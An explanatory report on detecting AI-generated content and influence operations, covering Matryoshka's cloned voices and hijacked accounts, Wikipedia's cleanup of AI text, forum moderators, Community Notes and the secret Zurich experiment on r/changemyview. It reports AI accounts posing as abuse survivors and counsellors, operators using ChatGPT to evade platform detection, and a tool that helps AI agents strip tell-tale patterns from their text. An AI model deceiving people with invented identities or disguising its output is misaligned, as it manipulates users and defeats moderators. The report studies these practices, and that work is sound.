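The operators later began cloning voices. The Insider's *Fake AI versions of world-renowned academics are spreading claims* describes a set of videos that Antibot4Navalny uncovered. Each video opens with real footage of an academic from a university such as Cambridge or Harvard. It then cuts to other images while a cloned voice continues, calling for an end to sanctions on Russia or for Ukraine to give up territory. The cut probably spared the makers from having to match lip movements to the false words.

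In one video Ronald Hutton, a historian at the University of Bristol, discusses folklore and then seems to call Volodymyr Zelensky a vampire. Antibot4Navalny and The Insider traced the original recording, in which he discussed folklore and vampires but never mentioned Ukraine. The university analysed the video at The Insider's request and confirmed the use of AI, and Hutton disowned the political statements. Few exposures of AI media have stronger evidence than this one, since the investigators had both the original recording and Hutton's word.

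AFP used the same method when the operation reached Bluesky, a rival to X. For *Pro-Russian disinformation makes its Bluesky debut* (2025), AFP journalists worked from the collective's data and identified about 50 posts. In one, a law professor at Aix-Marseille University appeared to blame a weak French economy for errors in organising the Olympic Games. AFP found the original on the university's Instagram account. In it, the professor reviewed the department's year and did not mention the economy.

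Researchers used an automated detector on the operation's pictures because there was no original recording to find. DOKMZ's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (2025), a repost of a news article, reports that the SightEngine tool gave a 99% likelihood that several images came from Flux AI, an image generator. Some of these images supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. The 99% is the software's own estimate for those pictures, not a measured accuracy rate.

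### The 2025 counts, and two platforms' responses

CheckFirst and another research organisation, Reset Tech, have tracked the operation in a series of reports. According to CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, they recorded more than 700 emails to targets and nearly 600 separate fakes between September 2024 and the spring of 2025. The operators misused the names, faces or logos of over 180 people and institutions.

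Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, another repost of the same article, reports that the researchers found 587 items in those eight months, most of them made with AI tools, compared with 230 between July 2023 and June 2024. The monthly average rose from about 19 to about 73. The operators very likely sped up, but the researchers had also learned where to look by then, and the operation had spread to more platforms.

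Bluesky acted against most of the accounts involved, while CheckFirst found that X lagged so far behind that it risked breaking the European Union's Digital Services Act. Antibot4Navalny's volunteers contributed to the removals on Bluesky by sharing a list of accounts there and asking users to report them. AFP later noted that most of the flagged posts had disappeared. Valentin Chatelet, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, told AFP that Bluesky's efforts were "rather efficient" but reactive.

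On X, even the victim of a fake could not always get it removed. Eric Stehr, a student standing for a German state parliament, asked X to take down one of several videos that falsely accused him of crimes and misconduct. Stehr told the broadcaster DW that X saw no reason to do so (Weber, 2026, *Fact check*). X, then still called Twitter, also made operations harder to find when it ended free access to the interface through which outside software could collect posts. Antibot4Navalny had used that access to search for fake accounts at scale with machine learning, and in the 2024 interview the group's leader said that they were still struggling to recover.

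### Stolen names, then stolen accounts

Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub began investigating the Bluesky branch of Matryoshka with help from Antibot4Navalny and a second collective, dTeam. In *Operation Overload*, Fecher, Warren and colleagues (2026) report that in January and February 2025, shortly before Germany's federal election, they observed that the network had taken the identities of moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff. Many people with accounts on X had not yet joined Bluesky, so an impostor could claim their names first. The fake accounts then promoted right-wing German politics.

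Looking for a person's past activity online exposed The Velvet Sundown, but it doesn't work against stolen identities. Someone who looks up an impersonated professor will find a real career, colleagues and years of old posts. Checking whether the professor's university page or older social media accounts link to the new profile is more useful. A missing link doesn't prove the profile is fake, though, because many real people never add one.

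By April 2026 the operators were breaking into real accounts. The New York Times reported that Clemson and dTeam had found hundreds of hijacked Bluesky accounts (republished in The Star as *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda*, 2026). One belonged to Ben Gilbert, a professor at the Colorado School of Mines who rarely posts and usually writes about natural resources. The hijackers used it to post a video blaming a shortage of police in France on French support for Ukraine. Gilbert found out when the newspaper contacted him. In a case like this the person and the account are real, so the main clue is that the post is out of character.

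Darren Linvill, co-director of the Clemson hub, had personally tracked a couple of hundred hijacked accounts and thought there were many more. Bluesky reported removing 4,907 accounts linked to state-backed influence between January and late May, about double the previous year's pace, according to Arab News' *Bluesky accounts hijacked in pro-Russia propaganda campaign* (2026). That total covers every state-backed operation Bluesky removed, so it can't be used to calculate what share of the hijacked accounts the researchers found.

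### Office hours before the German elections

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation with paid analysts, studied Matryoshka again before Germany's regional and municipal elections of September 2026. *An old dog with no new tricks* (Maristany de las Casas, 2026) reports 269 posts on X between 24 June and 1 September. About 40% of the videos seemed to have AI-generated voiceovers, some of which imitated celebrities.

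The posting schedule revealed more than the voices did. Every post appeared on a weekday between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. German time, and three in five appeared between 3 and 7 p.m. Most of the news outlets the operators impersonated were German, but only seven posts were in German. One Spanish post called Germany's Free Democratic Party (FDP) the "SvDP", which is how the name would be abbreviated in Russian. The operators also reused a doctored celebrity video from an earlier campaign against Ukraine, adding a new hashtag about dividing Germany.

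None of these signs depends on hearing that a voice is synthetic, so better voice cloning would not remove them. But operators could easily remove them by scheduling posts for Sunday morning or having a German speaker check the captions. ISD recommends combining the signs and not treating any one as proof.

DW's fact-checkers had already identified more than 180 fakes about the same elections by early August, using data from an archive that Antibot4Navalny maintains. Such an archive lets a newsroom show that a new video belongs to a campaign that began years ago. The collective also supplied the material for The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026), which describes 16 videos with CNN's logo.

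Outside researchers agree much more about which posts belong to Matryoshka than about who runs it. Public posts can show that accounts act together, but they rarely show who is paying. Clemson attributes the hijacking campaign to the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under Western sanctions. The Gnida Project, a group that investigates Russian disinformation using public sources, links Matryoshka to a unit reportedly controlled by Russian military intelligence. A German researcher told DW that it was very probably working for the Russian presidential administration. DW itself judged in August 2026 that nobody had established a definitive link to the Russian state.

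### Operations that volunteers did not find

Unlike volunteers, OpenAI can see what people type into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two clusters of accounts, both probably Chinese, that the company had banned. People in one cluster prompted ChatGPT in Simplified Chinese to write English comments in which supposed Americans blamed data centres for high electricity bills. They also had ChatGPT polish their work reports, which discussed how to create convincing personas and avoid detection by social media platforms.

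A reader on X would have seen a short complaint about electricity prices beside a link to a genuine news story. Many real Americans post the same thing. The evidence that exposed the operators was in their prompts, which volunteers could not have obtained.

OpenAI's evidence is also incomplete because it covers only the company's own models. During the same investigation, its staff found X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been compromised. None seemed to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the investigators relied on the kind of public evidence volunteers use. The accounts had few or no followers and dated from late 2025, and some had quoted the same post as the banned operation's accounts within a few hours. Outsiders can't inspect the prompts behind OpenAI's conclusions, and the company had a stake in the matter because the campaign targeted it and it uses data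 centres.

Much of the evidence in OpenAI's August 2026 report was public, so volunteers could have found it themselves. The company had banned accounts whose users wrote in Russian and told ChatGPT to hide any sign of it. The users were promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel that published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia. The institute's website didn't use text from OpenAI's models. OpenAI's investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere. One article on migration appeared under the name and photograph of an Australian food scientist.

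Brandt notes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the institute listed at least three current or former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations, the think tank where Brandt works. None of these experts had heard of the institute. The institute has disputed press coverage of OpenAI's findings. OpenAI could not establish how the operators in Russia were connected to a few people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute.

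Anyone could have searched for a sentence from one of those articles, or emailed one of the listed experts. The operators registered the website in February 2025, and a year and a half later OpenAI knew of no earlier report on the campaign. This is a rare documented miss, and it probably happened because few people visited the site.

The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) also worked from public evidence but compared whole channels over many months. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* describes 26 channels in English and Russian that mixed real news with invented events, such as the complete destruction of the Ukrainian port at Mykolaiv. Some video descriptions still contained a chatbot's suggestions for further edits, which a viewer of a single video could have noticed. Videos on one channel carried another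 channel's branding. Only a comparison of channels could show that eight of them stopped posting at the same time and later resumed together.

The figure of nearly two billion views covers the channels' lifetimes. DFRLab counted more than 1.8 billion, over a billion of them on a single channel. The oldest channel dates from 2007, and DFRLab suspects that someone turned the older ones into AI content farms only in 2025, so some of the views may belong to earlier videos. On 23 March 2026, when DFRLab published, 23 of the 26 channels were still active.

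New York Times journalists found a third public network by tracking AI-generated supporters of Donald Trump on TikTok from January 2026. They counted at least 304 accounts (*Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, 2026, republished by The Star). Avatars of women with different faces, in different places, spoke the same sentence above the same ungrammatical caption. At least 13 accounts had identical biographies. One avatar had a heavy foreign accent in her first two posts and an American one the next day. Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook.

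The reporters could show that many of the accounts were linked, but not who had made them or why. TikTok reviewed the 304 accounts and found "zero indication of covert influence operations". It concluded that they belonged to spammers seeking engagement, and began removing them. TikTok's conclusion deserves some weight because a platform can examine account records that reporters never see, but nobody outside the company can check it. Spammers and propagandists can leave the same signs of coordination, because both save money by reusing scripts.

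### Exposure and effect

Finding an operation does not show that it influenced anyone. Posts from the hijacked Bluesky accounts averaged 50 views before their removal. OpenAI rated the Chinese campaigns in the lowest category of the six-level Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads. It put the Burke Institute at the lower end of the third category. That operation's typical posts got few views, and the associated Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

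Large view counts, even when accurate, may also greatly overstate how many people watched. ISD found a Matryoshka post with 110,200 views, 405 likes and no comments, from an account with two followers. Another post went from nine views to 114,600 within minutes. ISD concluded that most of the engagement was probably artificial.

Some fakes reached a real audience. Millions of people saw Matryoshka's posts claiming that the US Agency for International Development had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine, and Linvill ranked that campaign among Russia's most successful. Several of the TikTok avatars had more than 35,000 followers, and judging by the comments, many users took them for real people. None of these investigations measured whether viewers changed their opinions or votes.

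Matryoshka's operators seem to want fact-checkers to debunk their fakes, because a debunking also spreads the claim. Joseph Bodnar of ISD calls the operation "a perception hack", meaning that its impact comes more from its reputation than from persuading people online. Maristany de las Casas warns that publicity can help the operators prove their relevance to whoever funds them. CheckFirst advises journalists to avoid reporting on isolated fakes and to always describe the wider campaign, an approach much like Antibot4Navalny's.

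Matryoshka has continued despite nearly three years of publicity. In November 2026, Antibot4Navalny gave reporters its findings on another campaign, before Spain's general election, for The Insider's *Russia’s Matryoshka bot network launches new campaign ahead of Spanish general election* (2026). The collective's leader told The Record in 2024 that the greatest success of such operations was making ordinary users suspect one another of being paid trolls.

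## How do Wikipedia editors, forum moderators and Community Notes writers find AI content?

Antibot4Navalny's volunteers choose which networks to pursue, but Wikipedia editors, forum moderators and writers of Community Notes (user-written corrections under posts on X) have to deal with whatever others post. Most of them look for AI alongside vandalism, spam and off-topic arguments. Researchers can count the thousands of tags and notes these volunteers leave, but the counts mostly show how often volunteers suspected AI and seldom show how often they were right.

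### Wikipedia's signs of AI writing

WikiProject AI Cleanup has tracked AI content on Wikipedia since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. One of its first tasks, in December 2023, was to check all 2,361 images that Wikimedia Commons, Wikipedia's image library, had filed as AI-generated. Members found only five articles that used such images to illustrate something other than AI, according to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/AI images in non-AI contexts*. The search covered only images already known to be AI-generated, so it could not find AI images uploaded as photographs.

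Wikipedia editors wrote a field guide to help identify undisclosed AI text. It lists typical phrases and formatting, with examples from real articles, drafts and comments. The signs include heavy use of "moreover", promotional words such as "breathtaking", and curly instead of straight quotation marks. All of these also occur in human writing, partly because language models learned from human writing, including Wikipedia, so the guide recommends looking for several signs together.

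A hypothetical example shows why this helps. Suppose a sign appears in 60% of AI-written articles and 20% of human ones, and that 5% of new articles are AI-written. An article with that sign has about a 14% chance of being AI-written. With three such signs, the chance rises to about 59% if the signs are independent, but they often aren't. A human press officer who calls a hotel "breathtaking" will probably also exaggerate its historical importance, so the second sign adds little evidence.

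References are better evidence than tone, because an editor can check whether the sources exist. Human writers often gush, but they rarely cite a journal article that doesn't exist. For a book, an editor can test the 13-digit ISBN that identifies it by multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding up the results. The total must be a multiple of 10. For 978-0-306-40615-7 it is 100. Changing the 5 near the end to a 6 makes the total 103, so that number can't be a valid ISBN. Digits made up at random fail this test nine times in ten. A mistyped ISBN will usually fail too, so the editor still has to look for the book. A pass proves little, since a chatbot can attach a real ISBN to the wrong title.

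### From a suspicious sentence to a deletion

Wikipedia's speedy-deletion rule of August 2025 relies on this stronger kind of evidence. According to 404 Media, an administrator can delete an article without the usual week of discussion if it contains text that a chatbot addressed to its user (such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on"), references to works that don't exist, or references unrelated to the subject (such as beetle research cited in an article on computer science). Stylistic signs of AI writing aren't enough on their own, according to *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.

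Suppose a new article on a stone bridge in a small Welsh town calls the view "breathtaking" and the bridge "a lasting symbol of resilience". An editor who checks new pages notices that each section ends with similar praise and that the quotation marks are curly. A proud local could also have written this, so the editor checks the references. The ISBN of a county history fails the checksum, and no library catalogue lists the title or the author. The link for a journal article leads to an unrelated paper on dairy farming. The editor nominates the page for speedy deletion, and an administrator repeats the checks and deletes it.

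If the county history were real and described the bridge but never mentioned the architect named in the article, the speedy-deletion rule would not apply. The editor could remove the claim, tag the article as possibly AI-generated, or propose deletion and wait. No one has proved in either case that a chatbot wrote the page.

Until March 2026, Wikipedia's guideline on AI covered only new articles written from scratch. On 20 March editors accepted a broader one, which prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. More than 40 editors discussed the change and overwhelmingly supported it (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Editors may still use a model to help with translation, or to suggest refinements to their own writing if it adds no content of its own. German Wikipedia had gone further in February, voting 208 to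 108 to ban AI text from discussion pages as well (The Decoder, *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). Such bans make it easier to justify removing AI text, but not to recognise it.

### How much AI text do Wikipedia editors catch?

Wikipedia editors who suspect AI can put a warning banner on a page, and these banners give the best count of suspicions so far. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, collected 11,882 banners placed on English Wikipedia between October 2024 and September 2026. The average rose from about 190 a month before December 2025 to more than 900 a month afterwards, which could reflect more AI text, more diligent editors or both. The researchers deliberately did not judge whether the banners were correct, so the count doesn't measure precision or recall. It probably also leaves out many of the worst articles,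 because the public can't see the history of pages that administrators have deleted.

The banners came from 797 editors, but three of them placed 70% of the banners that the researchers could trace to an editor. Relying on so few people makes the system fragile. The work has since spread out a little. Between June and September 2026, the busiest editor's share fell from 53% to 25%, and the number of editors placing banners each month rose from 128 to 163.

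Editors gave a reason on about half the banners. In December 2025, roughly 80% of those reasons described something in the text, such as a promotional tone. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and most linked to an outside authority instead, usually the cleanup project's noticeboard. A link can save an editor from repeating evidence already set out there, but someone who reads only the banner no longer learns what was wrong with the page.

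The field guide also seems to shape what editors notice, or at least what they write down. Morgenstern and colleagues measured this with Heaps' law, a formula for how the number of different words V grows with the length of a text N:

V = K × N^β

β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the guide and 0.60 for those that did not, and a lower β means more repetition. At those rates, doubling the text adds about 36% more distinct words in the first group and 52% in the second. Two editors who apply the same checklist are less independent than they appear, and a misleading item on the list may lead both to make the same mistake.

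The list may not work well elsewhere either. Morgenstern and colleagues also surveyed students in Vermont, who mostly thought that AI writing sounded neutral and unemotional. Wikipedia editors complained of the opposite, a tone too enthusiastic for an encyclopedia. Both groups seem to suspect AI when a text doesn't suit its setting, but a newcomer's own writing may not suit it either.

#### What a check of course articles turned up

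Wiki Education's courses bring in about 19% of new active editors on English Wikipedia, and the organisation has checked these editors' work more thoroughly than anyone has checked the site as a whole. In January 2026, Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reported on 3,078 articles that course participants had created since 2022. The detector Pangram flagged 178 of them, just under 6%, and none predated ChatGPT. About half the organisation's staff then spent a month reading the flagged articles and checking their sources.

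More than two-thirds of the flagged articles contained plausible sentences that cited real, relevant sources that did not support them. In most of the flagged articles, this was true of nearly every cited sentence. Staff had expected to find invented references, but only 7% of the flagged articles, about a dozen, had any.

That makes the speedy-deletion rule less useful, because its clearest evidence was missing from more than nine in ten of these articles. Students on supervised courses may be more careful about references than people who promote companies, so that evidence could be more common elsewhere. Still, an editor who only confirmed that each source exists would have passed most of these articles. To catch them, the editor would have to read the sources, which takes much longer than noticing a stock phrase.

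Many of the articles flagged in the review were still on Wikipedia when staff began cleaning up in the summer of 2025, and the oldest could have been there for more than two years. Most were probably newer, since the flagged share rose every term. One editor interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) had the impression that badly written AI content "gets removed pretty quickly". This is consistent with the review, because the course articles mostly looked acceptable at a glance. Wiki Education did not report how many AI-written course articles volunteers had already removed, so its figures don't establish what share of them volunteers catch or how long they typically last.

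Staff spent a month checking articles and proposed deleting several whose content they judged to be wholly fabricated, but other Wikipedia editors cancelled the proposals.

In the second half of 2025, Wiki Education began routinely checking participants' work with Pangram and automatically emailing anyone it flagged. Only 5% of participants triggered an alert in a live article, compared with the roughly 25% that the earlier trend had suggested. By mid-2026, the flagged share of student work, most of it in drafts, had fallen to just above 10%. The warnings probably helped, but there was no comparison group, and some students may have switched to tools whose output Pangram misses. Wiki Education says it has no good way to measure how much the detector misses. Few volunteer editors have a detector connected to every edit and paid colleagues to follow up each alert.

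### What forum moderators look for

Forum comments usually lack the references that editors can check in a Wikipedia article, so moderators rely more on evidence about the person who posted. In the summer of 2023, Lloyd and colleagues interviewed fifteen moderators who together oversaw more than 100 subreddits, ranging from under ten members to over 32 million. The researchers recruited mainly from the largest forums, so the sample does not represent Reddit as a whole. They also scanned published rules and found that only 4% of subreddits mentioned AI in theirs, compared with 20% of the largest 1%.

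Twelve moderators looked for patterns in the post, such as a comment that repeated the same point. Six looked at the account. One moderator of r/changemyview grew suspicious when a user's post read very differently from their replies to other people. Four relied on knowing how regulars write. Answers on r/AskHistorians, for example, tend to follow a recognisable form.

Four more relied on expertise. On r/museum, a forum about art, a previously unknown French academic painter from the sixteenth century would arouse suspicion because members know the established names. This is one of the better methods, since it tests claims rather than phrasing. But it detects falsehoods whether a person or an AI wrote them, and it would miss an accurate AI-written answer.

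Six moderators pasted posts into automated detectors, though they mostly didn't trust the results. A moderator of r/WritingPrompts, a forum for short fiction, said one tool flagged every poem as AI, apparently because poems are short. On r/changemyview, moderators also talk to the user.

Someone can paste a chatbot's answer in seconds, but a moderator has to read all of it, and chatbot answers tend to be long. Three moderators said AI had added to their workload. When many accounts used ChatGPT to post on r/AskHistorians, its volunteers had to ask Reddit's paid staff for help. Seven moderators thought AI posts had become rarer after their forum announced a rule on AI. They may be right, since a rule can deter well-meaning members, but they would have the same impression if people had become better at hiding their AI use.

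Most of the moderators were confident in their methods, but Lloyd and colleagues did not test those methods on content whose origin was known. The interviews also took place within a year of ChatGPT's release. They are good evidence of how moderators work, but not of how well the same methods detect content from the models of late 2026.

Lloyd and colleagues left the specific signs out of their paper to avoid helping people evade detection. Wikipedia's editors publish theirs in a guide, so anyone can learn to spot AI text and dispute the signs listed. But a developer has also used the guide to build Humanizer, a free add-on that tells AI agents which patterns to remove from a text. Morgenstern and colleagues report that by November 2026 it had more than 63,400 stars, the equivalent of bookmarks, on the code-sharing site GitHub.

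### How a Community Note becomes visible

On X, a Community Notes contributor who thinks a post is misleading writes a short note, usually with a link to evidence, and other contributors rate how helpful it is. The note starts with the status "Needs More Ratings". If enough raters who tend to disagree with one another rate it the same way, its status changes to "Helpful" or "Not Helpful". X shows ordinary users only notes with the "Helpful" status.

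X's software infers those outlooks from how people have rated other notes. In its basic form, the published scoring method treats each rating as a sum:

rating ≈ overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings. If only one political camp likes a note, the shared-politics term accounts for its support and its helpfulness score stays low. If both camps like it, shared politics can't explain the ratings, so the score rises. This makes it hard for one side to get a note approved alone. It can also delay a correct note that says a flattering picture of a politician is AI-generated, if the politician's supporters refuse to rate the note as helpful.

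In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected about 66,000 note-post pairs about images and 86,000 about videos from January 2021 to January 2026. About 16% of the image pairs and 13% of the video pairs concerned AI-generated media. Most of the rest concerned real pictures and footage with misleading captions.

| | AI images | Miscaptioned images | AI videos | Miscaptioned videos |
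|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time until someone writes a first note | 11.7 hours | 9.4 hours | 11.3 hours | 9.1 hours |
| Noted posts on which at least one note gets a final status | 30.5% | 28.4% | 36.2% | 29.5% |
| Share of notes with a final status that are "Helpful" | 69.4% | 66.8% | 81.4% | 71.1% |

The delay covers only the time until someone writes a note. Readers don't see the note until enough raters agree, so a visible correction takes longer. About two-thirds of the noted AI posts never had a note shown to readers. But Chrysidis and colleagues excluded posts that X or the users who posted them had removed, so the figures omit any successes in which a note led a user to delete a post.

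Half a day is a long time on X, especially for posts that spread widely. Among images that received notes, the AI-generated share was on average 1.56 times as high in each month's most popular 1% as it was overall. For videos, it was 1.25 times as high. Chrysidis and colleagues cite an earlier study that found no significant drop in engagement with misleading posts after X introduced notes everywhere, probably because the notes arrived too late.

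Raters agree on notes about AI videos more often than on notes about miscaptioned ones. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that AI media may still contain visible faults that make notes easier to verify. Contributors may also write notes mainly about the fakes they feel sure of, which would keep agreement high however many better fakes they missed. The dataset includes only posts with notes, so nobody can use it to calculate what share of AI media the notes cover.

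A "helpful" rating means that raters with different outlooks approved of a note. It doesn't measure accuracy, because they may all have trusted the same faulty evidence. The researchers sorted posts into AI-generated and other kinds using keywords in the notes and an AI model that read the notes along with the posts. When they checked samples by hand, they agreed with the labels for 91% of AI images and 87% of AI videos. These checks tested the sorting but did not independently verify where the media came from. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) has the same limit because it also relied on the text of notes to identify AI posts.

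Community Notes contributors increasingly link to answers from chatbots such as Grok as evidence that a picture is fake, so some notes aren't wholly human judgements. In the researchers' own test, though, a version of Grok labelled about one in five authentic images as AI-generated.

### When there is more than volunteers can check

By August 2026, about one in four web pages that search software could reach contained AI-generated text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), and the share had lately been growing by about eight percentage points a year. There is no reason to expect the number of volunteers to grow with it. Like Wikipedia, X relies on a few busy people. Chrysidis and colleagues cite a study in which a tenth of contributors wrote about 58% of Community Notes.

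Wikipedia editors have responded partly by checking less. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* said editors were "being overwhelmed" in the months before the March 2026 guideline. Wikipedia's page on presumptive removal of AI-generated content allows editors who have established that someone has a history of AI use to undo that person's changes to existing articles without reviewing each one. They can also nominate pages that are mostly that person's work for a special deletion process. This saves editors a lot of reading, but it will also remove some accurate, human-written sentences, and nobody will know how many because the changes aren't reviewed individually.

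Another approach is to make the person who added the text show that it is supported. Wiki Education removes flagged passages from live articles and asks the participant to quote the source paragraph that supports each claim. If the quotations support the claims, the text can return, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Since September 2026, English Wikipedia's editing software has also warned people who paste in text containing hidden data from a major chatbot. The warning should catch careless users before a volunteer has to, but people can avoid it by retyping the text.

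arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before formal review, chose to limit quantity. Since October 2026 it has accepted no more than two papers a month from each submitter, as a stopgap response to AI. A cap like this spares moderators from deciding who used a chatbot, and it falls equally on a prolific human author. It does nothing about the number of people submitting, and arXiv received a record number of papers in the cap's first month.

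## What happens when AI accounts are secretly placed in a community?

From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without the knowledge of its members, its moderators or Reddit. Because the number of accounts is known, they are better evidence of what communities miss than counts of Wikipedia banners and Community Notes, which leave out AI content that nobody suspected.

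### Four months on r/changemyview

The forum has nearly four million members. A member posts an opinion, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The researchers wanted to study persuasion, for which deltas were a ready-made measure, and their findings about detection were a by-product.

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an unsigned draft, describes the method. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without knowing about recent events, and randomly assigned each to receive one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies drew only on the post. Personalised replies also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a language model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments. The third kind came from a model with extra training on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 candidate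 replies to each post, and another model chose between them in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts then posted the winner, usually after about 15 minutes. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful.

Many of the comments included an invented personal background. One account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another wrote against Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments in the archive that the moderators later released, and it found first-person identity claims in 43% of them.

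The accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 deltas, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. In the draft, which covers 478 posts, personalised replies earned a delta 18% of the time and generic ones 17%, compared with about 3% for human replies. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) points out that some of those deltas may have come from other bots.

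### Did anyone notice?

The researchers wrote in their draft that users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". They had an interest in saying this because it made their findings more alarming, and they wrote it while the experiment was still running. But the people they deceived gave similar accounts. In *META*, the CMV Mod Team (2025) told members it had learned of the experiment from a message the researchers sent as a "disclosure step". The message arrived on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote that the moderators had not known about the work beforehand "and neither did we", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Ordinary members found out on 26 April, when the moderators told them.

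Some members may still have had doubts and scrolled on, or reported a comment privately. The forum's rules also seem to discourage open accusations. When the moderators announced the experiment, they explained that Rule 3 would not stop people from discussing the fake accounts under that post. Under such a rule, a lack of public accusations is weaker evidence that nobody suspected anything.

### The accounts Reddit stopped

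Reddit's own systems appear to have done better than its users at detecting the accounts. The researchers launched 34 accounts, and within two weeks Reddit had "shadow-banned" 21 of them, hiding their posts from everyone else. These figures come from the researchers and were reported by Ho in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*. Lee later wrote that Reddit had been "able to detect many of these fake accounts".

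Spam filters can catch a fake account without recognising AI text, because they commonly react to how an account behaves, such as how new it is, how fast it posts and whether it shares a network address with others. A group of accounts run by one team could easily trip such a filter even if people had typed every word. The 13 survivors are also evidence against the idea that Reddit recognised the writing. They used the same text-generating system and kept posting for months, so a filter that detected the style should have caught more of them. Nobody has published how many genuine accounts the filters hid in the same two weeks as the 21, so the filters' false-positive rate is unknown.

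### What a recall near zero means

Members had little chance to notice accounts whose posts Reddit was hiding, so only the other 13 fairly test the community. If members exposed none of them, recall was 0 out of 13, but the sample is small. If each account had a one-in-five chance of being exposed, all 13 would still escape about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). The result therefore makes it very unlikely that the forum catches most accounts of this kind, but it is compatible with catching one in ten. One team also ran all the accounts in the same way, so they are closer to a single test than to 13 separate ones.

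Members came to argue and had no particular reason to look for AI accounts. The 13 accounts together posted about 10 to 15 of the forum's roughly 7,000 daily comments, so someone who read 100 comments a day would have come across one of theirs about once a week.

A single comment gave readers little evidence that it was AI-generated. The typical one ran to 226 words, long enough for an argument and an anecdote, but readers can't check an anecdote from a pseudonymous stranger. The oddities are mainly visible when many comments are read together. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 75% of the comments appealed to outside sources and 65% to personal experience, whereas earlier studies had found no claim to authority in most human comments on the forum. Jaidka and Ahmed did not compare the bots with people arguing in the same threads. The lengths were also fairly uniform, with half between 200 and 256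 words. But the 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so readers hardly ever saw two together. To see the pattern, someone would have had to open an account's history, as some moderators do when a post already seems suspicious.

Inattention can't be the whole explanation, though, because people awarded 137 deltas and presumably read each comment with some care before doing so. But they were judging the argument, and readers have little reason to wonder who wrote a good argument.

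The experiment is good evidence of how an unsuspecting forum behaves, but not of whether its members could have picked out the AI accounts if asked. It probably also overstates how well communities would detect such accounts today, since the models it used, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, date from 2024.

### Why researchers are unlikely to repeat it

Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the moderators said they would have refused if asked. They also said the researchers had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The researchers' instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated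 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't.

The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the question was important enough to justify it, and that people who know about a test don't behave as they would with a real manipulator. They are probably right about the second point, which makes their data hard to replace. The university gave the project's leader a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The ethics committee now intends to coordinate with online communities before such studies. A moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who ask first, but once a forum tells its members that it has agreed to host AI accounts, researchers can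 no longer measure what unsuspecting people notice.

### Does it help to warn people?

Researchers can partly reproduce this situation by recruiting volunteers for a study and hiding only the AI. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025), 905 people agreed to take part in an online teamwork study. They held ten-minute text chats in groups of three, and nobody told them that some teammates might be AI. Afterwards, a survey asked what they thought each teammate was. They identified 30.8% of the AI teammates as AI, but also called 27.6% of the human ones AI. The question prompted plenty of suspicion, but participants could barely tell AI teammates from human ones.

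People do not necessarily become suspicious of an AI as they spend longer talking to it. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025), 22 people chatted for a week with two partners, one of them secretly an AI. They trusted the AI more than the human and were more likely to do what it asked (46% against 18%). The study measured trust and compliance, not how often participants detected the AI, but those who suspected it would probably have been warier.

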